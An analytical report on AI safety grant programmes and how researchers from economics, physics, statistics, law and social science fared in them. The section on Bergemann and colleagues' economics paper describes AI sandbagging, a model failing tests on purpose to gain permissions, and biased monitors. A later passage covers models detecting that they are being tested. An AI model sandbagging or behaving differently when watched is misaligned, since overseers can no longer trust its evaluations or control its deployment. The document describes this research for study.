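Schmidt Sciences uses both its own staff and external reviewers. For its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences published a list of common reasons why proposals fail:

- They have no central focus.
- They offer a new test or benchmark without a credible argument that it measures what it should.
- They describe methods vaguely, in phrases such as "we will explore", instead of naming experiments and baselines.
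- They do not explain what would follow from success, or what researchers would learn from failure.

A psychologist trained in measurement should find it easier than most computer scientists to argue that a test is valid. Naming the right baselines is harder for someone new to the field, because it requires knowing what others have tried. Applicants must also argue plausibly that their work would reduce risks from the most advanced AI systems, which may be difficult for a statistician who can show that a method is sound but doesn't know how a developer would use it.

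According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the organisers of the 2026 joint call do not accept or review letters of support. This may help applicants without contacts in AI safety. Junior faculty can also apply, but must show that they are able to make the project succeed.

The Alignment Project is run by a coalition whose partners can each score proposals by their own criteria, and some fund particular groups of researchers. The Canadian institute CIFAR, for example, paid for projects through its own research programme. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that two of its fellows were among four Canadian researchers whose projects were selected in this way. Having many funders gives an unusual proposal more chances of support, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because two equally good proposals may have different chances depending on which partner is interested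 in them.

### What is known about applicants' disciplines

The Alignment Project's applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which shows that news of the call travelled widely. Neither figure measures how many applicants worked outside machine learning. The average institution sent fewer than two applications, which could have come from any department.

The geographical figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The UK government reported that the 60 funded projects came from eight countries, so applicants in at least 34 countries received no funding. At a success rate of 7.5 per cent, a country would need about 13 applications to expect one award, so these results are unsurprising if most of the 34 countries had only a few applications.

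UK AISI describes the winners' fields, which include mathematics, economics and cognitive science, but judging how outside researchers fared also requires knowing the fields of everyone who applied. Suppose 15 of the 60 funded projects had principal investigators from outside machine learning. If 100 of the 800 applicants were outside researchers, 15 per cent of them succeeded, compared with about 6 per cent of everyone else. If 400 were, fewer than 4 per cent of them succeeded, compared with about 11 per cent of everyone else. The same list of awards could therefore be evidence of either a welcoming process or a serious barrier.

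To settle the matter, a funder would need to count applicants by discipline at the expression of interest, shortlist, full proposal and award stages. It should classify them by the principal investigator's training and recent publications, because a machine learning professor can apply under the heading of economic theory. It should also record whether the applicant had already worked on AI safety, as some outside researchers have, and whether the team included a machine learning researcher.

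UK AISI probably already has most of this information. Its application form asked for a research area and five previous outputs, so a staff member could classify 800 applications in a few weeks. Publishing totals for broad fields would not identify anyone.

Differences in success rates would still need explaining, because reviewers might undervalue proposals from other disciplines or those proposals might be weaker. Counting the reasons for rejection would help to separate these explanations. The funder could describe its research problems more clearly if outside researchers mostly failed on relevance, or change how reviewers apply the track record criterion if they mostly failed on that. It could also ask a second group of reviewers to score the same EOIs with names and publication lists removed, then see whether outside researchers moved up the ranking.

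### Help for shortlisted applicants

The Alignment Project's shortlisted applicants had four weeks to work with a research sponsor on their plan, budget and theory of change (how the research would lead to safer AI). UK AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, offers similar help, but the process typically takes two weeks, according to AISI's *Grants*.

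This help addresses weaknesses in a newcomer's proposal. A complexity theorist may have a good theorem in mind but not know which assumptions a developer could satisfy. A psychologist may not know what it costs to run 50,000 conversations with a model. A sponsor can answer such questions in an afternoon, while the applicant might need months alone.

UK AISI told applicants to address all five criteria, including the team's track record, in both the EOI and the full proposal. An outside researcher whose publication record seemed weak would therefore face the same doubt at both stages, and a sponsor could not supply the missing publications.

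The greater limitation is that the help begins after seven in eight applicants have already failed, so even excellent help could hardly make up for a disadvantage at the first stage. In a hypothetical call with 800 applicants, half of them outside researchers, reviewers shortlist 32 outside researchers and 69 others. If sponsors then help so effectively that both groups succeed at the same rate, outside researchers win 19 of the 60 grants. To win half the grants, 30 of the 32 outside researchers would have to succeed, compared with 30 of the 69 others.

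For shortlisted applicants, help with the proposal risks only postponing the difficulty until the project begins. The final panel is independent of the sponsors, so sponsors can't approve proposals they helped to write, but the panel may struggle to tell how much of a polished proposal reflects the applicant's own understanding. The UK AI Security Institute reduces this risk by continuing its support after the award. It sets the frequency of progress reports according to how much input a project needs from its sponsor, and the monitoring may include meetings with that sponsor.

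Applicants to the Alignment Project had much less help before the deadline for expressions of interest. They could attend one webinar and read a public Q&A document, but the institute did not reply to individual emails. It stopped taking questions on 13 August 2025, four weeks before the deadline, so anyone who heard about the call after that could not ask whether an idea was in scope.

Other funders have offered applicants more help at this stage. For its 2025 call, Schmidt Sciences scheduled three two-hour office-hour sessions before EOIs were due. Open Philanthropy told some applicants to "revise and resubmit" their EOIs and kept its form open for an extra three months to let them do so. Resubmission gives a newcomer with a good idea and a poor first draft another chance, which matters more than help with a budget that most applicants will never need to write.

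Such feedback mainly takes staff time. Commenting on 800 EOIs for 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, or five weeks for one full-time person. That is little work for a £27 million fund, but UK AISI had planned only one week for the whole first review, and few people know enough about both alignment and economics to write useful comments on an economist's proposal.

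## Which projects were funded and from which fields

The UK AI Security Institute described the Alignment Project's first 60 awards as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but did not give a number for each. Counting the outside researchers who won would require knowing each recipient's background, because people who already work in machine learning can win awards for topics from other fields. For example, Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto, a computer scientist who studies language models, won an award to develop safety guarantees from game theory, a standard tool in economics.

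The classification below is based on the department and earlier publications of each project's lead researcher. A project is "outside" if both are mainly in a field other than machine learning, "mixed" if only one is or if the researcher works in two fields, and "machine learning" otherwise. Robotics, language processing and most other branches of AI count as machine learning, because otherwise many computer scientists who won awards in 2015, before deep learning became dominant in AI, would be classed as outsiders.

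### The count

Open Philanthropy names 24 recipients of its April 2022 awards. The Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI publish full lists of winners, but the table covers only winners named in press announcements from the funders or the winners' institutions. It leaves out Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and Schmidt's later awards.

| Awards | Projects or recipients | Classified | Outside | Mixed | Machine learning |
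|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | 37 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Philanthropy, April 2022 | 24 named | 21 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Schmidt Sciences, February 2025 | 27 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 60 or slightly more | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Only the 2022 row is close to a complete count. Of its 24 recipients, one (4 per cent) was clearly from outside machine learning. Gabriel Recchia trained in cognitive science and won an award for work on human feedback. Including the mixed cases raises the share to 25 per cent. Three recipients without an institution were too hard to classify. Open Philanthropy lists universities but not departments, so the classification relies on what is generally known about each person, and checking full CVs might change one or two classifications.

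The other rows are samples drawn from publicity. UK AISI chose three projects to show the range of its portfolio, and selecting for range favours unusual projects. A school of economics can also be expected to announce an award to an economist. The 4 in 11 for the Alignment Project is therefore probably higher than the share among all its awards.

Of the eleven projects, UK AISI described three. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four in Canada, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers two at Stanford. The Toulouse School of Economics announced one in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen announced the last.

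| Lead researchers | Home field | Question | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) | Economics | Which rules would make an AI honest and obedient? | Outside |
| Alex Smolin (Toulouse), Piotr Dworczak (Northwestern) | Economics | How should people deal with an AI whose aims may differ from theirs? | Outside |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Physics | Can training have predictable results? | Outside |
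| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Physics | Do models learn what really generates their data? | Outside |
| John Duchi, with Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari (Stanford) | Statistics and electrical engineering | What data do agents need to reflect people's honest preferences? | Mixed |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | Management science and engineering | How could training produce a catastrophically misaligned AI? | Mixed |
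| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Statistics | How often does a model fail when failures are extremely rare? | Mixed |
| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Statistics | Can further training reliably correct bad behaviour? | Mixed |
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Computer science | Can game theory guarantee safety among many AI agents? | Machine learning |
| LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio (Montreal) | Machine learning | Can an AI be safe by design? | Machine learning |
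| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping (Tübingen) | Machine learning | Can models tell when someone is testing them? | Machine learning |

The four Canadian projects may not be among the 60. Brooks writes that they "join" the Alignment Project, and the project's website now gives the number of awards as "over 60". If those four are excluded, the announcements show only that outside researchers lead at least three of the 60 projects, or 5 per cent.

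### Statisticians who already work in machine learning

Most of the uncertainty in the count comes from statisticians. Open Philanthropy's 2022 list includes David Blei, who holds posts in statistics and computer science at Columbia. Blei trained as a computer scientist and is best known for topic models, a standard machine learning method for sorting documents by theme. Victor Veitch, a statistician at the University of Chicago, publishes regularly at machine learning conferences. John Duchi of Stanford, whose post is in statistics and electrical engineering, helped invent AdaGrad, an algorithm for training models. Jiang and Kong are statisticians at the University of Alberta, but both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which support AI researchers.

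Blei and Duchi brought their tools into machine learning long before these calls existed, so they add little if the funder's aim is to bring new tools into AI. If the aim is to get more capable people working on safety, they count as much as anyone, and may even be the most productive recruits, since they know the statistics and can also run the experiments.

Outsiders lead eight of the eleven Alignment Project awards in the table if the mixed cases count as outsiders, but machine learning researchers lead seven if those cases count as machine learning researchers.

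Three mixed cases remain. Samuel Bowman, on the 2022 list, had a post in linguistics at New York University but published mainly on language models. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan is a computer scientist who has written extensively about auctions and markets. Van Roy works in a department of management science and engineering but is well known for research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

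### Economics: an AI that may hide its abilities

Bergemann and Morris are the clearest example of what the Alignment Project hoped for, since they are leading economists working on a problem in their own specialism. They proposed to study how an AI's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, as well as "memory design", which has no real human counterpart. An inventor can't let a buyer examine a secret idea before paying, because the buyer can't unlearn it. But an AI acting for the buyer could examine the idea, report whether it is worth the price, and then have its memory erased.

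In September 2026, about six months after the award announcement, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) presented a more general theory, in which a developer knows neither an AI's preferences nor its capabilities. The developer sets rules in advance for which actions to reward or allow, based on what the AI reports about itself.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that AIs can pretend in only one direction. A strong AI can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak one can't pass a test that is beyond it. Economists modeling such problems have often assumed instead that any person can pretend to be any other. Under their assumption, Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle, a basic result in mechanism design, which lets the developer consider only rules under which the AI does best by describing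 itself honestly and then following instructions. These rules must also deter the AI from lying about itself and then disobeying the instructions it receives as a result.

#### When testing helps

In most of the paper's examples, the human wants an action a to match the state of the world θ and loses (a − θ)² when it does not. The AI has a bias b and loses (a − θ − b)², so it prefers the action θ + b.

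Suppose an AI buys supplies. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the AI always wants to spend $20 more than that. The human's loss is the square of the error, so with no limit on spending it is always 20² = 400. The best limit the developer can set is $80. The AI still overspends by $20 when the right amount is below $60. When the right amount is higher, the AI spends $80, which is the average right amount in that range. The human's mean loss falls to about 293. If the AI had no bias, it would be best to set no limit.

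The developer would therefore like to test each model and give it the limit that suits it. Whether this works depends on how bias and ability go together:

- If the stronger models are less biased, they have every reason to show what they can do, because they gain more freedom by it. The weaker and more biased models can't imitate them. The developer does as well as if the abilities and biases of every model were known.
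- If the stronger models are more biased, they will fail the test on purpose to get the freedom meant for weak models. The developer can then do no better than give every model the same permissions, and asking models to reveal their type is useless.

This matters because AI companies already use evaluations to decide how widely to deploy a model. The theory does not show which case applies to real models, and this could differ between developers.

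#### A weak monitor for a strong AI

Rewards can do more than permissions. If the developer charges the purchasing AI 40 points per dollar, the AI will minimise (a − θ − 20)² + 40a, which is lowest at a = θ. The penalty cancels the bias exactly, so the developer needs to know the bias but not the right amount to spend.

Bergemann and colleagues let a weaker AI supply that knowledge. This monitor can't judge the right action itself, but it can see the stronger AI's bias, for example by reading its written reasoning, and then choose the reward schedule. But the monitor may be biased too. If it wanted to overspend by $5, it would set the penalty at 30 points per dollar instead of 40, and the purchasing AI would spend $5 too much. The economists prove that a developer can prevent this by choosing the menu of schedules so that, whatever the two biases are, the monitor does best by picking the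 schedule that leads the stronger AI to the human's preferred action.

In the model, a developer can also bring about any outcome it wants from a group of AIs that hold different beliefs about one another. It does this by rewarding each AI for accurately predicting the others' reports, using a scoring rule that gives honest predictions the highest score on average. This works because there is no limit on how many points the developer can award. The economists treat the result as a benchmark and note that present AIs may not have sophisticated beliefs about one another, though future ones might.

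The results depend on AIs having preferences in the economist's sense. Bergemann and colleagues reply that an auctioneer can raise money without understanding how bidders' brains work, and that "AI preferences" may be shorthand for coherent behaviour. This is a fair defence of using the theory to predict what a finished model will do. The defence is weaker for rewards, because an AI must care about the points as well as whatever it already wants, and training with rewards may change its aims instead of giving it a reason to act against them. The paper contains no experiments. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples oversimplified and hope empirical work will follow.

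### Physics: an optimiser with a known distribution of results

Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Ganguli, who works on physics, neuroscience and machine learning, want to make the outcome of training predictable. During training, an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Existing optimisers produce good models, but nobody can predict which of the many possible solutions they will reach.

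They use Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which Silverstein and the physicist G. Bruno De Luca developed. A common optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, behaves like a ball rolling into a valley with friction, which loses energy and settles at the bottom. ECD has no friction. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) compares it to a snowball that grows heavier as it descends. Because its energy stays constant, the extra mass slows it down, so it spends most of its time where the loss is low.

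In the simplest version, the mass is (F − F₀)^(−η), where F is the current loss, F₀ is an estimate of the lowest possible loss and η is a setting the researcher chooses. If the motion is chaotic enough to explore the whole landscape, the probability of ending at a given set of parameters is proportional to

(F − F₀)^(−ηd/2),

where d is the number of parameters. For a toy model with 20 parameters and η = 1, the exponent is −10. A point whose loss is 0.1 above the minimum is then 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as one whose loss is 0.2 above it.

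*Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein, 2023) found that a version of ECD matched or beat popular optimisers on a wide range of problems. But it did poorly on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Silverstein and colleagues traced the failure to a symmetry.

A transformer contains many attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on the others. A head compares two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. The comparison depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so if training rotates both lists together, the output does not change. The head's other two sets of parameters have a similar symmetry. In physics, every continuous symmetry of this kind implies a conserved quantity, which for rotations is angular momentum. ECD's total energy is fixed, so any energy that goes into these rotations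 is unavailable for reducing the loss. The conserved quantities also make the motion less chaotic, which makes the probability formula less reliable.

There are few useless directions. In the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each of the 144 heads has 2 × 2,016 of them, for a total of 580,608, or about 0.5 per cent of the number of parameters. As a simple remedy, Silverstein and colleagues add random numbers to the queries and to one other part of each head, drawing new numbers for each batch of training data. This gives each head a preferred direction and breaks the symmetry.

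Silverstein and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with four optimisers and measured prediction errors and logical reasoning. With the change, ECD became competitive with SOAP, one of the best existing optimisers. ECD also needs less memory, because it stores two numbers per parameter while SOAP and similar methods store about three. As the researchers had expected on theoretical grounds, the heads also used the new direction to emphasise or play down meaningful classes of words, which makes the heads easier to interpret.

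The funded project builds on this work, which came out a few weeks before the awards. According to UK AISI, the project will test ECD at a meaningful scale and find out whether predictability allows control, such as steering training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

That last step is the hardest. The formula depends only on the loss, and a safe model can have the same loss as one that merely passes safety evaluations. When it does, any single set of parameters for one kind of model is as likely as any single set for the other. Which kind training produces will then depend on how many sets of parameters correspond to each, which the formula doesn't give. Researchers would have to estimate those numbers or change the loss to separate the two kinds.

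Yonatan Kahn's project instead uses physics as a source of data. Kahn proposes to train networks on particle collisions simulated from parameters that physicists have chosen, then test whether the networks recover those parameters and how this changes as the networks and datasets grow. Researchers can't check whether a language model has learned the true process that generates human text, because nobody knows what that process is.

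### Statistics: comparing models that almost never fail

Bei Jiang's project addresses failures too rare to observe. Brooks says it is meant to make it possible to compare models, set safety standards and detect when a new version is worse than the last.

When failures are rare, one model can fail 100 times as often as another and both can still get a perfect score on an ordinary test. Jiang intends to use other fields' standard statistical tools for rare events, which people who evaluate language models seldom use.

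Kong's related project is about the further training that developers often use to correct bad behaviour in a released model. Some behaviours may resist correction, and a developer with few examples of them may be unable to tell whether the training has worked. Kong wants to establish statistically when developers can trust this training and when a system needs a more fundamental safeguard.

Both awards are small. CIFAR gives each of the four Canadian projects $165,000 (presumably Canadian dollars) for one year, plus computing and expert support, with a possible second year. The money could employ one or two people per project. The ELLIS Institute's award pays for five full-time researchers for two years.

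### Complexity theory and cognitive science: borrowed ideas

UK AISI's call had sections for complexity theorists and cognitive scientists, and its announcement listed cognitive science among the winning fields. No researcher from either field leads any of the eleven projects in the table, but machine learning groups lead two that use ideas from these fields.

LawZero's Scientist AI divides work as an interactive proof does, with one component proposing hypotheses and a verifier checking them. LawZero plans to train the verifier to have as little agency as possible, so that it has no goals that would give it a reason to deceive people. The two components communicate in ordinary language, which should let people follow the reasoning. A separate system records where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, to help the model distinguish facts from opinions.

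The resemblance to complexity theory is limited, because the guarantees of interactive proofs hold under precise conditions, usually in a formal language. A verifier that reads English has no such guarantee, since a sentence can be ambiguous and the verifier is a trained network that can make mistakes. A complexity theorist could help by working out which weaker guarantees still hold.

The ELLIS Institute's team studies test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. Psychologists have long had the same problem with people, who often behave better when they know an experimenter is watching or try to give the results they think the experimenter wants. They respond by disguising the purpose of a study or observing people in everyday settings. These methods may only partly work on models, because a model may have read thousands of published tests, including descriptions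 of the disguises. However, researchers can also examine a model's internal activity and run the same model thousands of times with small changes to the scenario.

Duchi's project, on the data that would make agents reflect honest human preferences, also deals with a topic familiar to psychologists. Haste, flattery or the order of the answers may influence a person's choice between two answers.

### The 2015 awards: weapons and the economy

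The Future of Life Institute funded the projects furthest from machine learning. The institute's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) highlights a project by the Stanford economist Michael Webb on keeping AI's economic effects beneficial, and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for research on AI policy.

It also funded Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of war, to study how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". Diplomats and campaigners use this phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, but it is hard to decide what "meaningful" requires. If an officer must approve every target a system selects, and the system presents 100 targets in ten minutes, the officer has six seconds for each. The officer is formally in control but cannot check whether any of the targets is a hospital.

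Who is responsible for a mistake is a question for philosophers and lawyers, because measuring the officer's reaction time won't answer it. They use conceptual analysis and the law of armed conflict to work out what a commander must know, and be able to stop, before it is fair to hold them responsible, and what this requires of the weapon's design and the chain of command. None of the later technical calls had an obvious place for such a project. Schmidt Sciences excluded policy research from its calls, and the Alignment Project's list of areas had no section for law.

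The computer scientists who won awards in 2015 also differed from later winners. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main association of AI researchers, studied how a system can recognise situations its designers never anticipated. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on robots that explain their decisions. Francesca Rossi praised the programme for its "multidisciplinarity" and said it filled a gap in international funding.

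### Whether open calls mostly fund established machine learning groups

Researchers in machine learning or closely related parts of AI made up 15 of the 24 named recipients (63 per cent) of Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards, and most were professors at well-known universities. Four of the 24 were listed without an institution, so the funder was evidently willing to support individuals, though nearly everyone it chose already worked with AI.

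Open Philanthropy asked for projects on deep learning systems and made awards that fit the call, in interpretability, truthful AI, human feedback and risk measurement. An economist would have had little reason to apply, so the awards can't show how reviewers would have treated an application from one.

The evidence on Schmidt's first awards is more limited but suggests the same pattern. Its announcement named Bengio, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) adds two computer scientists at the University of Illinois. All five work in computer science, although Narayanan is also known for privacy and technology policy. Schmidt Sciences wanted "concrete, implementable" methods for testing language models, which favours people who already build and test them. The call had also invited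 tools from statistics and metrology, and an announcement that names the most famous winners could easily leave out a statistician. The other 22 projects, listed on Schmidt's website, would show whether it did.

The Alignment Project is the best test of the claim that such calls mostly fund established machine learning groups, because UK AISI deliberately invited people from other disciplines. The claim is doubtful here, though not refuted. Three of the eleven publicised projects went to such groups, or seven if the mixed cases count as machine learning. The claim would hold for the whole portfolio if these groups received at least 31 of the 60 awards, and the announcements are not enough to tell whether they did.

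UK AISI's call gave complexity theorists more than twice as many sample problems as economists, yet the eleven publicised projects include two by teams of economists and none by complexity theorists. With so few projects, this could be chance. It may also reflect which projects were publicised, since a project linking economics and AI is easier to explain in a press release than one on the complexity of debate protocols.

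Machine learning researchers sometimes get money for the same work from more than one funder. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of an extra training stage meant to improve a model's behaviour, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Bengio is among Schmidt's first grantees, and the organisation he founded won an award from the Alignment Project, which Schmidt also helps fund. An economist whose work fits only the Alignment Project has fewer chances of getting a grant.

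In the same paper, the researchers used AI, under their own supervision, to help devise and run their experiments. This may reduce the advantage machine learning groups get from having many programmers, if AI can do work for which a psychologist would once have needed an engineer. The psychologist would still need to be able to tell when the AI had run the wrong experiment.

The winners are better described as established researchers than as machine learning researchers. Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs at Yale and MIT, and Silverstein was a prominent physicist long before working on optimisers. Smolin, an assistant professor, is an exception. Famous researchers may write better proposals, but they can also take up a new subject at little risk to their careers. A young economist who spends two years on AI may have trouble publishing the results in the journals that matter for promotion.

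## Separate calls for social scientists, lawyers and humanities scholars

No lawyer, sociologist or political scientist leads any of the eleven publicised Alignment Project awards. Funders mostly reach these fields through separate calls, partly because of how they organise their staff. Open Philanthropy had one team for technical research and another for AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed technical and governance calls, along with others meant to bring more people into the field. Schmidt Sciences excluded socio-technical research from its SAFE-AI programme because it planned separate grants for that work.

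### Open Philanthropy's call on AI governance

Julian Hazell announced the call in July 2024 in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*. Anyone could apply, from any country and with or without a university post. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, suggested spending no more than an hour on the EOI and expected a full proposal to take two to six hours. It wanted work in six areas:

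- **Technical AI governance:** tools and facts that make rules workable, such as ways to protect a model's parameters from theft.
- **Policy development:** proposals detailed enough for governments to debate and carry out.
- **Frontier company policy:** practices for the leading AI developers, such as reporting incidents or promising to take a set precaution if a model shows a dangerous ability.
- **International AI governance:** ways for states to cooperate.
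- **Law:** questions such as who is liable for harm and whether competition law allows AI companies to coordinate on safety.
- **Strategic analysis and threat modelling:** research on how AI might cause a catastrophe, and how soon.

Only one of these areas is a discipline, but the funder's suggested research included historical case studies of dangerous technologies, which would suit a historian, and comparisons with organisations that rarely have accidents, which would suit a sociologist. Computer scientists could also apply, especially in the first area.

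The main restriction was that the work had to bear on global catastrophic risks, so a sociologist studying bias in hiring software would normally have been ineligible. The funder also said that applicants would probably do better if they knew the thinking behind its AI grants, and supplied a reading list, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Even so, a law professor had to learn the funder's way of reasoning as well as the subject, because staff judged whether applicants were "scope sensitive", a term common among effective altruists for giving bigger problems proportionately more weight.

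Applicants could propose research, training or mentorship programmes, general support for an existing organisation, or other projects such as conferences and databases of AI incidents. The funder held requests for general support to a higher standard. It preferred research projects to have a leader with a record of high-quality work, not necessarily on AI, and to be based at an established institution such as a think tank or academic laboratory. Applicants without such a record could strengthen their case by naming expert advisers.

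First grants would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The funder preferred that smaller projects seek money elsewhere, but would consider them if other funders had turned them down. Grants of this size suit a research centre better than a single scholar. Open Philanthropy has funded individual scholars with much smaller grants, including $39,000 for Yan Zhang's research on forecasting and governance (*San José State University AI Research*) and $19,783 for the law professor Gabriel Weil (*Touro College & University System AI Governance Legal Research*).

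#### More applications than the staff could review

On 16 October 2024, three months after the launch, Open Philanthropy announced that the number of applications had "overwhelmed our staff capacity to review them", but did not give the number. It kept the call open and warned that it would now reject some applications it would previously have taken further. A lawyer's proposal that would have passed the first stage in September might therefore have been rejected in November. Open Philanthropy did not plan to give feedback on most EOIs, so the lawyer might not have known whether the idea was weak or the staff were busy.

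Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026 so that its staff could recruit founders directly. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists a scorecard of AI companies and more specialised auditors among the projects the funder wanted someone to start, and acknowledges that recruiting takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications. This is a loss for outside researchers, because staff are unlikely to recruit a law professor they have never heard of. The funder expects to open more governance calls but has not set a date.

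#### The grants that followed

Good Ventures attributes at least three grants to the call. The largest gave $2,725,000 in April 2025 to a laboratory led by Noam Kolt (Good Ventures, *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab*). According to LawAI's *Prof Noam Kolt*, Kolt holds posts in law and computer science, and the laboratory combines methods from those two fields and social science. One of its subjects is legal alignment, or getting AI systems to act within the law. For example, an AI agent told to collect debts should not threaten the debtors, even if its instructions do not mention threats. Researchers can test this by giving models such tasks and recording which laws they break.

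Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* reports a grant of $443,732 over two years to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, for a project led by Matt Sheehan on international governance. Carnegie had already received support in 2022. The third grant, of $500,000, paid for a 15-week leadership course in AI safety at Speculative Technologies, according to Good Ventures.

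These grants total about $3.7 million. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* describes a larger single grant, $5.4 million over four years for a programme in technical AI governance, which Good Ventures does not attribute to the call. Open Philanthropy had also reached lawyers without a call. Its *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a grant of $1.5 million in May 2017, seven years before the governance call opened.

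### The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, opened a government-funded programme in October 2024. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) distinguishes model safety, which means making models themselves safer, from systemic safety, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of their use. For example, if a model can help with cyberattacks, a model safety researcher would try to stop it from doing so, while a systemic safety researcher would look for ways to make a hospital's computers harder to attack.

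The AI Safety Institute was unusually direct about wanting newcomers. It hoped to fund groups "we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". The institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explained that studying AI in schools, hospitals or banks requires understanding people and institutions as well as technology. Applicants needed a leader based in the UK, though up to 30 per cent of a grant could go to partners abroad.

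The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that the institute chose 20 of more than 300 applications. This success rate of under 7 per cent was slightly lower than the Alignment Project's. Over 150 external reviewers helped cut the applications to a shortlist of 82, which an expert panel assessed before the institute made its choice. The institute had warned that it might choose part of the shortlist at random. Some funders do this when reviewers cannot reliably separate proposals of similar quality, and it can help newcomers whose work reviewers find hard to classify. In the announcement, the institute does not say whether it did so.

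Each award was for up to £200,000, with a total of at most £4 million, and the projects were to run for about 12 months. The table lists the eight projects led or co-led by a social scientist, lawyer or philosopher, based on what is generally known of the leaders' work.

| Leaders | Subject | Leaders from these fields |
|---|---|---|
| Gina Neff (Queen Mary) | How workers can respond to risks from AI | Neff, a sociologist |
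| Carl Macrae (Nottingham) | How to investigate AI incidents and learn from them | Macrae, who studies organisations |
| Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva, Sam Stockwell (Alan Turing Institute) | AI disinformation and public disorder during security incidents | All three, in security policy |
| Nick Hawes, Ruth Chang (Oxford) | How an AI should make hard choices | Chang, a philosopher |
| Brian Sheil, Jennifer Schooling, Maya Indira Ganesh (Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin) | Safe use of AI in the public sector | Ganesh, a social researcher |
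| Mark McGill, Richard Jones, Tanaya Guha (Glasgow, Edinburgh) | Risks from AI in wearable devices | Jones, in law and criminology |
| Shoaib Ehsan, Jack Stilgoe, Michael Milford (Southampton, UCL, Queensland) | Models that can work out where a photograph was taken | Stilgoe, in science policy |
| Farhana Ferdousi Liza, Shoaib Ahmed, Katherine Deane (East Anglia, Sussex) | Resilience and accountability in the use of AI | Ahmed, in accounting |

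Social scientists alone lead three of the 20 projects. Caitlin Bentley's project on the skills people need to work with AI and an Ulster University project on AI in judges' decisions are harder to classify. Mixed teams lead five more, and the institute names an engineer or computer scientist first in each, though the order may not show who directs the work. Engineers, computer scientists and practitioners lead the remaining ten, which cover subjects such as telecom networks and driverless cars.

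Neff's project is an example of research led by a social scientist. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Claudine Tinsman*, the researchers work with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress to design ways for front-line staff to monitor AI at work. Neff, a sociologist, hired Tinsman, who has a doctorate in cyber security, to carry out the research. More often, a computer scientist brings in someone to study the users.

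Macrae has written about how airlines learn from near misses. Air accident investigators examine training, procedures and cockpit design as well as the pilot's mistake. Similarly, an AI model's error might do harm only because a manager had removed a second check.

Chang is known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Suppose someone cannot choose between a career in law and one in music. If the two were equal, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would settle the choice, but it usually doesn't. A system that gives every option a single score cannot represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. A system that could recognise such choices might leave them to a person.

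Most of this research is AI safety in the broad sense, but little of it concerns systems that pursue goals nobody intended. The projects on competition and cooperation among AI agents come closest, and computer scientists lead them. The institute's call asked about risks over the next two to five years, so it suited different people than Open Philanthropy's did. Neff's project would probably have been ineligible for Open Philanthropy's call, since few workplace risks are globally catastrophic.

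The government also had an economic motive. In *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said his focus was "speeding up the adoption of AI across the country". Nothing in the published rules prevented a researcher from concluding that a public service should not use AI at all, but that advice would have been unwelcome to the government as sponsor.

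### Other calls in 2025 and 2026

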